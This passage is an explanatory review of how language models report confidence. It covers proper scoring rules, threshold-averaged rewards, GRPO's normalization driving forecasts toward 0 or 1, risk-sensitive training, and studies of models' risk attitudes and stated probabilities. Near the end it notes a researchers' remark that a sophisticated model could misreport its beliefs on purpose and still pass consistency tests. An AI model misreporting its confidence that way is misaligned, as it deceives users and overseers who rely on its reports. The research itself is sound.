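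They then had the model state a confidence s, and a program answered on its behalf for every threshold t up to s and abstained for every t above it. The reward is the average over all thresholds. A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. With a continuous range of thresholds, every change in s changes the decision for some users, so the averaged rule is strictly proper.

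Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use the same idea for evaluation. Their Behavioral Alignment Score averages Kalai and colleagues' points evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1. Adding up the points for all t below s gives

- s for a correct answer;
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

The expected score is s + (1 − p)·ln(1 − s). Its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero at s = p, so the honest report maximizes the expected score.

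Wu, Liu and colleagues rescale the points at each threshold to run from −1 to 1 before averaging. This multiplies the points by 2(1 − t), which gives the most cautious users less weight. The average over evenly spread thresholds is then 2s·1[correct] − s², which is RLCR's reward written another way. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weighting of thresholds gives a proper rule that never favours a deliberately wrong answer. They also prove the converse for smooth rewards, that every reward with these properties is a weighted average over thresholds, apart from fixed amounts for correct and wrong answers.

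The risk attitude in these derivations is the user's. The model's reward is an average over users, and plain training maximizes its expected value, so the best report is honest whether most users are bold or cautious. A cautious user can set a higher threshold. If the model had already lowered its reported confidence to allow for risk, a user with a strict threshold would be counting the same caution twice.

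The weighting does affect which mistakes lower the expected reward most. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by the same 0.04 under RLCR. Under the BAS formula, reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.130 and reporting 0.5 by only 0.047, so a model that can't learn the exact number loses less reward by erring low. Tan and colleagues trained models on a range of such rewards and found that the reports tended to err in the direction that lost less reward. These models could look risk averse or risk seeking, although their training was risk neutral.

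Under BAS, stating zero confidence in everything scores 0, while one wrong answer at 0.99 confidence scores −3.6. All twelve models that Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For users with evenly spread thresholds, the models' confidence reports were worse than no reports.

Averaging the training reward over thresholds worked much better than stating a single threshold in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths and measured how much its ratio of correct to wrong answers improved when it could abstain. On a hard maths test, the gain was 0.806 on a log scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5, a far larger model from 2025. The gain measures how well a model abstains on questions it would get wrong, so GPT-5 may still have solved more of the problems.

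### What GRPO does to a score

Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which departs from the plain update in one important way. For each prompt, it

1. samples a group of responses, often between 4 and 32;
2. scores every response;
3. subtracts the group's average score from each score;
4. divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero;
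5. uses the quotient, called the advantage, in place of R − b in the update, with a limit on how far one round of updates can change the model.

The third step is harmless. Bereket and Leskovec show that subtracting the group's average multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, without changing its direction. The fourth step keeps updates at a similar size from prompt to prompt. With a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, its effect is mild. In *CurveRL*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that for large groups this step weights each prompt by 1/√(m(1 − m)), where m is the share of responses that are correct. Prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right then count for more, but a correct response still scores higher than a wrong one on every prompt.

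A score for a probability report behaves differently, because all the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose a model forecasts an event that has a 0.7 chance of happening, and a group of four responses reports 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The standard deviation of their quadratic scores is 0.043 if the event happens and 0.099 if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the scores about 2.3 times as much when the event does not happen. The table shows the average effect, given the 0.7 chance.

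| Report | Score minus group average, event happens | Score minus group average, event does not happen | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | +0.055 | −0.145 | −0.005 | +0.46 |

Without the division, the honest report of 0.7 gains probability and the other two lose equal amounts. With the division, 0.8 gains the most, because its larger loss when the event doesn't happen shrinks too much to balance its gain when the event happens.

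### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a random rate of "yes" answers. Their minimal model chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category and received the logarithmic score as its reward. Standard GRPO drove the model to 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and to 0.01 for every category below. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when the researchers left out the division. If the rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a model that states only 0.01 or 0.99 should be off by about 0.24 on average, so the distortion was as large as the permitted range allowed.

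PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that subtract a baseline but skip the group-level division, also produced calibrated models. Making the limit on updates much tighter changed almost nothing, so that limit, the other suspected step in GRPO, does not explain the miscalibration.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on laboratory results. The model read the name of a gene and a description of a cell trait, then stated the probability that suppressing the gene would have a strong effect on the trait. The calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO's division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The GRPO error was measured late in training, well after that model's performance on validation data had begun to fall. The researchers chose this point to see where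 the training was heading. Stopping early would probably have given a smaller error.

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. Let p(k) be the probability of outcome k given the evidence that the model has found, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores across the model's possible reports if outcome k occurs. For large groups, the normalized update points towards the report

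target(k) = [p(k)/(σ(k) + ε)] / Σⱼ [p(j)/(σ(j) + ε)].

The target forecast is each outcome's probability divided by the spread of its scores, rescaled so that the results sum to 1. It is honest only if all the spreads are equal. If the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, the target is more extreme than the honest report. With three or more outcomes, other patterns of spreads can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

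The proof assumes that every response in the group works from the same evidence. This was not true of the researchers' own system, AlphaBet, in which a large language model searches a dated news archive before forecasting, and different responses find different articles. They therefore tested the effect directly by training the model on events from the prediction market Polymarket, with and without the division, using first the quadratic and then the logarithmic score as the reward.

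In both cases, the division made forecasts on later events progressively worse by both scores, so the harm was not specific to the score used as the reward. Accuracy did not change significantly. The forecasts had become too extreme, and in a breakdown of the quadratic score, most of the loss came from poorer calibration rather than from a weaker ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

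### Why the reports run to 0 or 1

In Ye and colleagues' formula for two outcomes, the target odds are the true odds multiplied by σ₀/σ₁, where σ₁ is the spread of the scores if the event happens and σ₀ is the spread if it does not. This ratio is easy to work out for a policy whose reports cluster tightly around some value r.

Let d be the small standard deviation of the reports themselves. Near r, a smooth score is almost a straight line, so its spread is roughly its slope times d. If S₁′(r) and S₀′(r) are the slopes of the two scores at r, then σ₁ ≈ |S₁′(r)|·d and σ₀ ≈ |S₀′(r)|·d. In a proper rule, a reporter with belief r does best by reporting r, so the slopes must satisfy

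r·S₁′(r) + (1 − r)·S₀′(r) = 0.

Hence σ₀/σ₁ = r/(1 − r). The width d cancels, and so does everything specific to the rule. When ε is negligible, every smooth, strictly proper rule has the same target:

target odds = [p/(1 − p)] · [r/(1 − r)].

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model has learned to report 0.7. The target odds are then (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, which is a probability of 0.845. The model is exactly right, and the update still moves it away. As its reports rise, the target rises ahead of them:

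| Reports cluster at | Target when the true probability is 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 |
| 0.845 | 0.927 |
| 0.927 | 0.967 |
| 0.967 | 0.986 |

These are successive targets, and real training moves only part of the way towards each before the target moves again. But the target's log-odds always equal the current report's log-odds plus logit p. When p is above 1/2, the target is always above the current report, so the report rises until it reaches the highest number the model can state. When p is below 1/2, the report falls to the lowest. Bereket and Leskovec's 20 categories followed this pattern. At p = 1/2, the target equals the current report, so training doesn't correct an error in either direction.

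The derivation assumes that the model's reports are clustered, and proper scores encourage clustering. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that under the quadratic rule, a model that varies its number at random lowers its expected score by exactly the variance of that number. Training therefore favours a consistent report. When the reports are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal by symmetry, and Bereket and Leskovec find almost no bias in their simulations. The bias appears as the model settles on a report, even if that report is correct.

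The equation looks like the first-order condition for a reporter with a nonlinear utility, with r/(1 − r) in place of the ratio of slopes U′(S₁)/U′(S₀). Under the logarithmic rule, the risk-seeking reporter with θ = −1 has this same ratio and in effect faces the linear score. Once the reports have clustered, dividing by the spread also makes any smooth proper score linear, because it cancels the changes in slope that made the rule proper.

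However, no fixed utility function describes what GRPO does. A fixed utility function would always give a score of −0.09 the same value, but the value GRPO gives it depends on how spread out the scores in its group are. The tilt therefore depends on the current policy and changes during training.

This affects which remedies work. Making all payments smaller brings a reporter with exponential utility closer to honesty, but making every score in a group ten times smaller shrinks the standard deviation equally, so the advantages hardly change. Ye and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any rescaling that applies to only one outcome, so a designer can't restore the balance by giving larger rewards when the unlikely outcome occurs. Random all-or-nothing rewards, which neutralize a curved utility, would not generally help either, because their spread would still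 differ between outcomes.

The effective remedy is to leave out the division, a small change to the code. RLCR's developers did so for a different reason: they thought it might help the model learn from examples where its confidence was badly off. RLCR's good calibration is therefore evidence about a proper reward combined with an update that keeps it proper. The same reward with standard GRPO might give a different result.

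The size of the distortion is hard to predict when a model states confidence in its own answer, because a group of responses may include both right and wrong answers. Standard GRPO then divides the rewards for both by the same standard deviation, which in a large group only changes how much the whole prompt counts. The distortion should return when every response to a prompt is right or every response is wrong, because the group then shares one outcome, as it does in forecasting. This reasoning, which comes from the algebra and not from experiments, suggests that standard GRPO distorts a model's confidence in its own answers less than it distorts forecasts of events.

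Fan and colleagues train the confidence number directly instead of through a reward. They reserve two tokens in the model's vocabulary, read the confidence from the relative probability of the two, and fit it by regression to a mix of the answer's own correctness and the group's average accuracy. The gradient of the squared error then trains the number, so there is no group of sampled numbers to normalize. A reward that depends on the number still trains the written analysis before it, and this reward is normalized within the group. They also found that written confidences had collapsed to a handful of values even after RLCR-style training, so correct and wrong answers often received the same number. A different reward would not by itself fix this, because a calibrated model can still state only a few distinct numbers.

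### Deliberately risk-seeking training

Some developers make training risk seeking on purpose. A model that already favours one way of solving a problem may never try a better one, because plain training mostly reinforces what the model already does. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward on each prompt with

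(1/β) · log E[exp(β·R)],

where E is the average over the model's responses. This is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, with β = −θ. As β approaches zero it becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the highest reward that any response earns. A negative β makes training risk averse. In the update, the advantage of a response becomes

(1/β) · [exp(β·R) / average of exp(β·R) − 1],

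so rare successes on hard problems count for much more.

In a toy problem with 100 options, the researchers started the policy near an option with a reward of 0.6, while a distant option had a reward of 1. Plain training stayed at the first option. Training with β of 4 or more found the better one, though very large values slowed learning. On maths problems, the method raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, and single attempts did as well as before or better.

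Those experiments rewarded solutions to maths problems, not probability reports, so the effect on stated confidence is a prediction from the exponential-utility formulas. The predicted effect depends on whether the outcome varies within a group.

Suppose a model states its confidence in its own answers and gets a certain prompt right with probability p. The average inside the logarithm is then p·exp(β·S₁) + (1 − p)·exp(β·S₀). Maximizing this is the risk-seeking reporter's problem, with p in place of the belief. At β = 0.5, a model that is right 90% of the time does best by stating 0.933 under the quadratic rule and 0.988 under the logarithmic rule. At β = 4, the value that Jiang and colleagues needed for exploration in their toy problem, the model does best under the quadratic rule by stating about 0.98 or more whenever p is above one half, which would make its confidence nearly useless.

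Event forecasting should turn out differently, because all the responses to one question face the same outcome and Jiang and colleagues' formula takes the logarithm separately for each prompt. Once the reports settle near one value r, every response to a question earns nearly the same score, so the certainty equivalent is close to that score. The objective averaged over questions is then close to p·S₁(r) + (1 − p)·S₀(r), which an honest report maximizes. If the code averaged exp(β·R) over all questions without taking the logarithm for each one, the risk-seeking formula would apply to forecasts too.

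One could test this directly by training copies of one model to state confidence in their own answers, with β set to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The reward should be the quadratic score alone, applied only to the part of the response that states the confidence, so that a bonus for correct answers doesn't also shift the stated confidence. On prompts that the model gets right 90% of the time, the formulas predict stated confidences of 0.862, 0.9 and 0.933, respectively. The same three values of β should make little difference to forecasts of news events.

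## The risk attitudes that language models show in their choices

When a model reads about a score in its prompt, we can't derive its risk attitude from a training formula. Researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour, mostly by offering it gambles. Most models are cautious about large sums, but their risk attitude often differs from task to task, and in some small models it changes with the wording of the question.

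### Fitting a utility curve to choices

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two annual investment portfolios. They gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) and told the models to answer only A or B.

To pick each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary an output score and converts the scores to probabilities. At the standard sampling setting, the log-odds of answering A instead of B equal the difference between their scores, z_A − z_B. A single run of each of the seven models with public weights therefore shows how strongly it leans towards one portfolio, whereas an experimenter would have to ask a person the same question many times to learn this.

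The next step is to assume a form for the utility function. Buchanan and Foster use x − c·x² for a return of x per cent. A positive c means risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality and a negative c means risk seeking. A portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ then has the expected utility

V = μ − c·R, where R = μ² + σ².

They also assume that the gap between the two output scores is proportional to the gap in expected utility:

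z_A − z_B = κ·[(μ_A − μ_B) − c·(R_A − R_B)].

Here κ measures how closely the answers follow utility. A regression over 680 pairs of portfolios estimates a slope of κ for the difference in μ and a slope of −κc for the difference in R. Dividing the second slope by the first and changing the sign gives c.

Suppose one portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30 points, and another returns 18% with a standard deviation of 55. The second has an expected return 8 points higher, but its R is 3,349 instead of 1,000. A model with this utility function prefers the second only if 8 > 2,349·c, which means c is below 0.0034. Its choice between the two therefore shows whether c is above or below 0.0034, and choices between other pairs narrow the range.

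Models often favour an option because of its label or position, so the researchers asked each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and took half the difference between the two gaps to cancel any constant preference for one position. They could not see all the output scores of the five proprietary models, so they sampled those models' answers to 400 questions repeatedly, in both orders, and looked for the κ and c that made the observed answers most likely.

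All twelve models were risk averse, with c between 0.003 and 0.011. In the example above, the two Qwen models would lean slightly towards the riskier portfolio and the other ten towards the safer one.

The estimate assumes that c and κ are the same for every question and that the curve has roughly the right shape. The second assumption is questionable because the function x − c·x² peaks at x = 1/(2c), so for Ministral 3, the most risk-averse model, raising a return beyond about 44% would reduce utility. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' score gaps on the pairs that the researchers had selected for precision, but only 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random. But the values of c hardly changed between the two sets, so c seems more reliable than the curve as a whole.

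### Caution with large sums, arithmetic with small ones

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, most of them with reasoning switched on. Their lottery questions measure risk attitudes without requiring a utility function. Each question lists choices between the same gamble and a rising sure payment, and the payment at which the model switches from the gamble is its certainty equivalent. A consistent chooser switches only once. The researchers dropped 25 models that failed this or other tests of consistency and economic reasoning.

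With a prize of $10, 14 of the remaining 29 models scored exactly as someone who maximizes the average payment would. Fish and colleagues report that models often treat such questions as maths problems. With prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, all 29 were risk averse. They valued the gambles at 32% below their expected payoffs on average, from 5% below for Grok 4.3 to 51% below for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When offered a choice between a sure $30,000 and a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average, Claude Opus 5 took the sure payment and Grok 4.20 took the gamble.

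These prompts requested advice for a user who had been offered the money. A guaranteed $30,000 is the sensible choice for most people, so the answers may reflect a judgment about what is good for the user rather than the model's own attitude to risk.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that the 20 models they tested fell into two groups. Reasoning models came close to maximizing the expected payoff, and their choices depended little on the order of the options or on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational and more sensitive to both. Comparisons between paired open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

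A prompt that offers a few points for a probability report is more like the $10 gambles than the $10 million ones. A reasoning model might therefore treat it as a maths problem and work out that an honest report has the highest expected score. This is a guess from the lottery results, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that is cautious with millions of dollars will also be cautious with points.

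### Whether the attitude is stable

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) argues that some models have a stable attitude to risk. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, assigned levels of urgency to synthetic patients and divided money between investments. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. The researchers used regression to estimate the expected decision at every danger rating, then averaged these estimates to measure how boldly a model or person acts at a given level of perceived danger.

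Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was 0.33, which could easily arise by chance with six models. The perfect agreement appears only after leaving out the model that disagreed, so I would treat it as only suggestive.

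Sun and colleagues also found that the models' risk attitudes fell within a narrow part of the human range. But their measure can only rank models and people against one another, because the triage task penalized underrating a patient's urgency more than overrating it, and so even a risk-neutral agent would lean towards caution. The method also accepts the danger ratings as given, so a model that exaggerates danger and then acts boldly gets the same score as one that rates danger accurately and seeks risk.

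Fish and colleagues found less agreement between tasks. They gave their models questionnaires about activities such as skydiving and asked them for advice on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. Models whose questionnaire answers showed more willingness to take risks also gave riskier advice. Their lottery choices predicted neither the questionnaire answers nor the advice. Claude Opus 5 was the fourth most risk tolerant of the 29 models on the main questionnaire and the third most risk averse on the large lotteries. The human participants showed only part of this pattern. Among the 254 who rated advice on their own dilemmas, questionnaire answers predicted which advice they preferred, but lottery choices did not. Among the other 293, who wrote advice for someone else, neither measure predicted how risky their advice was.

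Wording also affects risk attitudes, at least in small models that answer immediately. Buchanan and Foster changed only the text around the portfolios. A compact version listed the numbers with little else, and a neutral version used synonyms such as "select" for "choose". They also let four models reason before answering. The table gives the estimated c in each case.

| Model | Standard wording | Compact wording | Neutral wording | Standard, with reasoning first |
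|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | not tested |

A change in layout moved Llama 3.1 8B from clearly risk averse to almost exactly risk neutral. A change like this also affects any attempt to correct the model's reports for risk aversion. Suppose that the model reports 0.75 to the investor, and assume, arbitrarily, that one point of the investor's payment counts like one percentage point of return. Near a return of zero, the fitted curve bends like an exponential utility with θ = 2c. Correcting the report with the c from the standard wording gives a belief of 0.88, while the c from the compact wording gives 0.75. If the model has no stable utility, this kind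 of correction can't recover its belief.

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that a risk-averse chooser should never want, because it had a lower return and more risk than the first two. If a model has a stable utility, the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other should stay the same, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. No model fully passed this test. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with an average score that corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2. The factor was between 5 and 6 for GPT-4o and about 15 for Gemma 4, which had been very steady across wordings. A model that states a confidence from 0 to 100 is choosing among 101 options, so a utility function fitted to pairs may not predict its reports well.

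The order in which the portfolios are listed also determines some choices. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, every open model picked it wherever it appeared. When the choice involved a trade-off between the two, 14% of choices followed the position instead of the portfolio. This rose to 42% for pairs with equal fitted utility. Averaging over both orders removes much of this effect from the estimate of c, but the single answer that a user receives is still just as subject to it.

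The models did much better on other tests of rationality. All twelve consistently preferred a portfolio that was better on both counts, and their rankings of three portfolios rarely formed a cycle. Buchanan and Foster tested mostly small or older models, and Fish and colleagues found that more capable models answered more consistently in all three kinds of test, so today's strongest models may have a steadier risk attitude than the table suggests. Even consistent answers to lotteries would not explain a model's behaviour elsewhere, since lottery answers failed to predict advice under nearly all the prompts and levels of reasoning tested.

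### What post-training changes

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. An early experiment in *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) suggests that it can make a model more cautious. A Mistral model that leaned towards risk seeking gave mostly risk-neutral answers after fine-tuning for harmlessness, and a mixture of risk-neutral and risk-averse answers after fine-tuning for honesty. Fine-tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty together made risk-averse answers much more common. The experiment covered one family of models from several years ago, so it shows that such a shift can happen but provides little evidence of how common it is.

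Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested whether any utility function fits the choices of language models. They offered thousands of pairs of gambles to six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and fitted linear, exponential, prospect-theory and other utility functions to the models' choices. They then checked how often the best one predicted choices they had not used for fitting, where guessing would be right half the time.

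| Model | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | base | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | reasoning | 60% |

Instruction tuning seems to make choices more orderly. The best-fitting curves were often not concave, so orderly choices were not always risk averse.

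Wang and colleagues limited every answer to 50 tokens and used examples to push the reasoning model towards answering with a single letter, so it had almost no room to reason. I think its poor result, which appears to contradict Ge and colleagues, is due more to this format than to how reasoning models behave.

### Setting the attitude by prompt or by fine-tuning

Prompts can raise or lower the risk tolerance a model shows. Wang and colleagues gave six models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, and all six scored in the "average" band under neutral instructions. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 22.7 under those instructions, 15.9 when told to play a cautious character such as a retiree on a fixed income, and 44.6 when told to play a character such as an aggressive trader.

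Giving a model a particular degree of risk aversion is harder. Wang and colleagues showed models up to 40 example choices generated from a target utility function, but the models got no better at following it. Fine-tuning did work, and the more effective of two methods was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The trained models matched the target's choices on 85% to 98% of new pairs. A perfect copy would have scored 94% to nearly 100%, because the target's choices were partly random. In a separate questionnaire, the training changed answers about financial risk much more than answers about health, ethical, recreational and social risks.

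Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to have a c of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and another to have a c of 0.0045. On new portfolios they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. An earlier version of the training had also hit both targets, but adding a useless third portfolio still changed the near-neutral model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other by a factor of about 4.6. After they added penalties for such inconsistencies, the factor fell to about 1.1. So a model can show the intended c when choosing between two options and still lack a stable utility function.

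### From gambles to stated confidence

A model's risk attitude in gambles does not show that its stated confidence is distorted. The shading derived earlier occurs only if the model chooses its number to maximize the expected utility of its score. Most requests for confidence attach no payoff to the answer, so the curvature of a utility function cannot affect it. Even when the prompt includes a payoff, the evidence above concerns money for a user or an investor, and points may affect a model's choices differently or not at all.

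Risk aversion also cannot explain the models' overconfidence, because it pushes reports in the opposite direction. To find out whether incentives affect stated confidence, researchers have to change the payoff in the prompt and see whether the reports change.

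## Whether stated incentives change the confidence a model reports

The simplest test for shading is to ask a model for the same probability twice, once with no score mentioned and once with the scoring rule in the prompt.

### Announcing a squared-error score

Yamin and colleagues made this comparison on four medical tasks: estimating the probability of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in a child and colic in a crying infant. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. Each task had 200 cases, and they repeated every question five times. In the plain prompt, they asked only for the probability. In the other, they first stated that the loss would be the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, then asked for the model's best estimate.

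| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers, plain prompt | Root-mean-square gap between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Two independent answers to the same prompt typically differ by about 1.4 times their standard deviation. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the gap between prompts is smaller than that, so announcing the score made no more difference than asking again. (For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the gap is smaller even than the standard deviation, which independent answers should not produce, so the two columns may not be exactly comparable.) Llama 4 Scout's answers did change when the score was announced. Resampling alone would give a gap of about 0.14, and the excess corresponds to a typical shift of roughly 0.17.

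These figures do not show which way Llama's answers moved, because squaring the differences removes their sign. Risk aversion should move answers towards 1/2 and risk seeking should move them away from it, but if the extra text merely disrupted the model's answers, they could move in either direction from case to case.

The small gaps for the other models don't rule out mild shading either. With θ = 1, a reporter who believes 0.9 reports 0.825 under the quadratic rule. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, noise alone would produce an expected gap of about 0.16, and a systematic shift of that size would raise it only to about 0.17. A signed average would be much more sensitive, and with 1,000 pairs of answers per task it should detect an average movement towards 1/2 as small as 0.02.

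### Whether decisions match the reported belief

Yamin and colleagues' main tests don't use payments. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether it could make a diagnosis and which one it would make if it had to. This gave three possible actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability contains all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the action should add no further information about that.

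Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of disease for each of 100 patients, diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and defers on the other 60. If 30% of each group are ill, the report passes the test. If 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 are ill, it fails, because the model diagnosed the disease more often in patients who were ill, even though it reported the same probability for everyone.

The test needs no assumption about the model's utility function. A cautious doctor might defer at a belief of 0.3 where a bold one would diagnose, but each doctor, apart from chance, treats two patients alike when they hold the same belief about both. The researchers prove that this holds for a wide class of nearly rational decision-makers, and for people with loss aversion and probability weighting. An unusual attitude to risk in the decisions therefore can't explain a failed test.

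All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To judge how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared prediction error by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Only the average reductions for Llama and for GPT-5 with high reasoning were clearly above zero.

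Some of this may come from chance rather than knowledge the model left out of its report. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each one. In the two models they tested this way, about half the variation in the answers came from the line of reasoning. A report and an action from separate conversations therefore rest on different assessments of the patient, and two imperfect assessments usually predict illness better than one.

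The test also cannot detect a distortion that gives each belief its own report. Suppose a risk-averse model believes 0.9 for one group of patients and 0.7 for another, but reports 0.75 and 0.60. Sorting patients by report produces the same groups as sorting them by belief, so the action adds no more information than it would if the model reported its beliefs. The test would detect only a distortion that merges different beliefs, such as a cluster of reports at exactly 0.5.

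Yamin and colleagues' second test has the same limitation. It checks that the model's choices shift towards actions that suit an ill patient as the reported probability rises, and shading the reports doesn't change their order. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed. If a model passes both tests, a nearly rational decision-maker who held the reported beliefs could have acted as it did. The researchers point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport on purpose and still pass.

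### The same choice as a threshold, a cost or a bet

Smolin and Wilder came closer to measuring an attitude to risk. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is a werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case: three to ask how likely the event was, one to ask for a plain decision, and twelve to ask for a decision under stated conditions.

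Those twelve prompts formed four matched sets of three. In the kidney task, for example, one prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 5%. The second said that missing a case was 19 times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that gained 19 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average result should screen the patient or take the bet once the probability reaches 5%. The other sets used ratios of 9, 4 and 2, which correspond to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

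The researchers then inferred a single hidden belief z for each case from the model's answers, on a scale fixed by its stated probabilities. For each decision prompt they fitted

log-odds of acting = α + β · logit z,

and took the value of z at which the model was equally likely to act or not as its threshold. With the strongest models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. Their numbers were therefore closely connected to their choices.

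Weaker models often required a higher probability to take an action when it was described as a bet than when it was described another way. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed almost no difference and came closest to the instructed thresholds. Smolin and Wilder mention that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet, but do not argue that it does.

Their design allows a sharper test, because the three descriptions are equivalent only for a risk-neutral agent. Declining a bet is safe, so risk aversion raises the probability needed to accept one. With error costs, the large loss comes from *not* screening, so risk aversion lowers the threshold for screening. For an agent with exponential utility, the odds at the threshold are (e^θ − 1)/(1 − e^(−θk)) for a bet that gains k points and (e^θ − 1)/(e^(θk) − 1) for a cost ratio of k. At θ = 0.1 per point, this gives:

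| Ratio k | Risk-neutral threshold | Threshold for the bet | Threshold with error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 24.2% | 17.6% |
| 9 | 10% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 5% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

If a model's thresholds moved apart like this, and moved furthest at the highest ratio, risk aversion would be a good explanation. If the threshold were higher only for bets, a simpler explanation would fit. The prompt asks whether the model would recommend betting on a patient's kidney disease, and a model might be less likely to recommend such a bet whatever the odds.

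Even a clear result would concern decisions to bet, and a model could be reluctant to bet yet state its probabilities honestly.

### Answering under penalties

The first experiments on penalties seem to show the opposite tendency, towards recklessness. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned 0, with λ as high as 100. Answering maximises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for 100. The models hardly ever abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that most of them usually got wrong.

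The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's average score, divided by 1 + λ, by 0.31 to 0.69. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09. The stated confidence was therefore useful, although the models had not used it this way. But it was so inflated that all ten models still scored below the zero they would have earned by answering nothing. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain changed very little.

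Stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose. The researchers describe this in one place as a failure to take costs into account and in another as a desirable property. The second description is better, because the score depended only on the answer and the decision to abstain, so a model had nothing to gain by changing its stated confidence. For the same reason, the result can't show whether models distort their confidence when it is scored.

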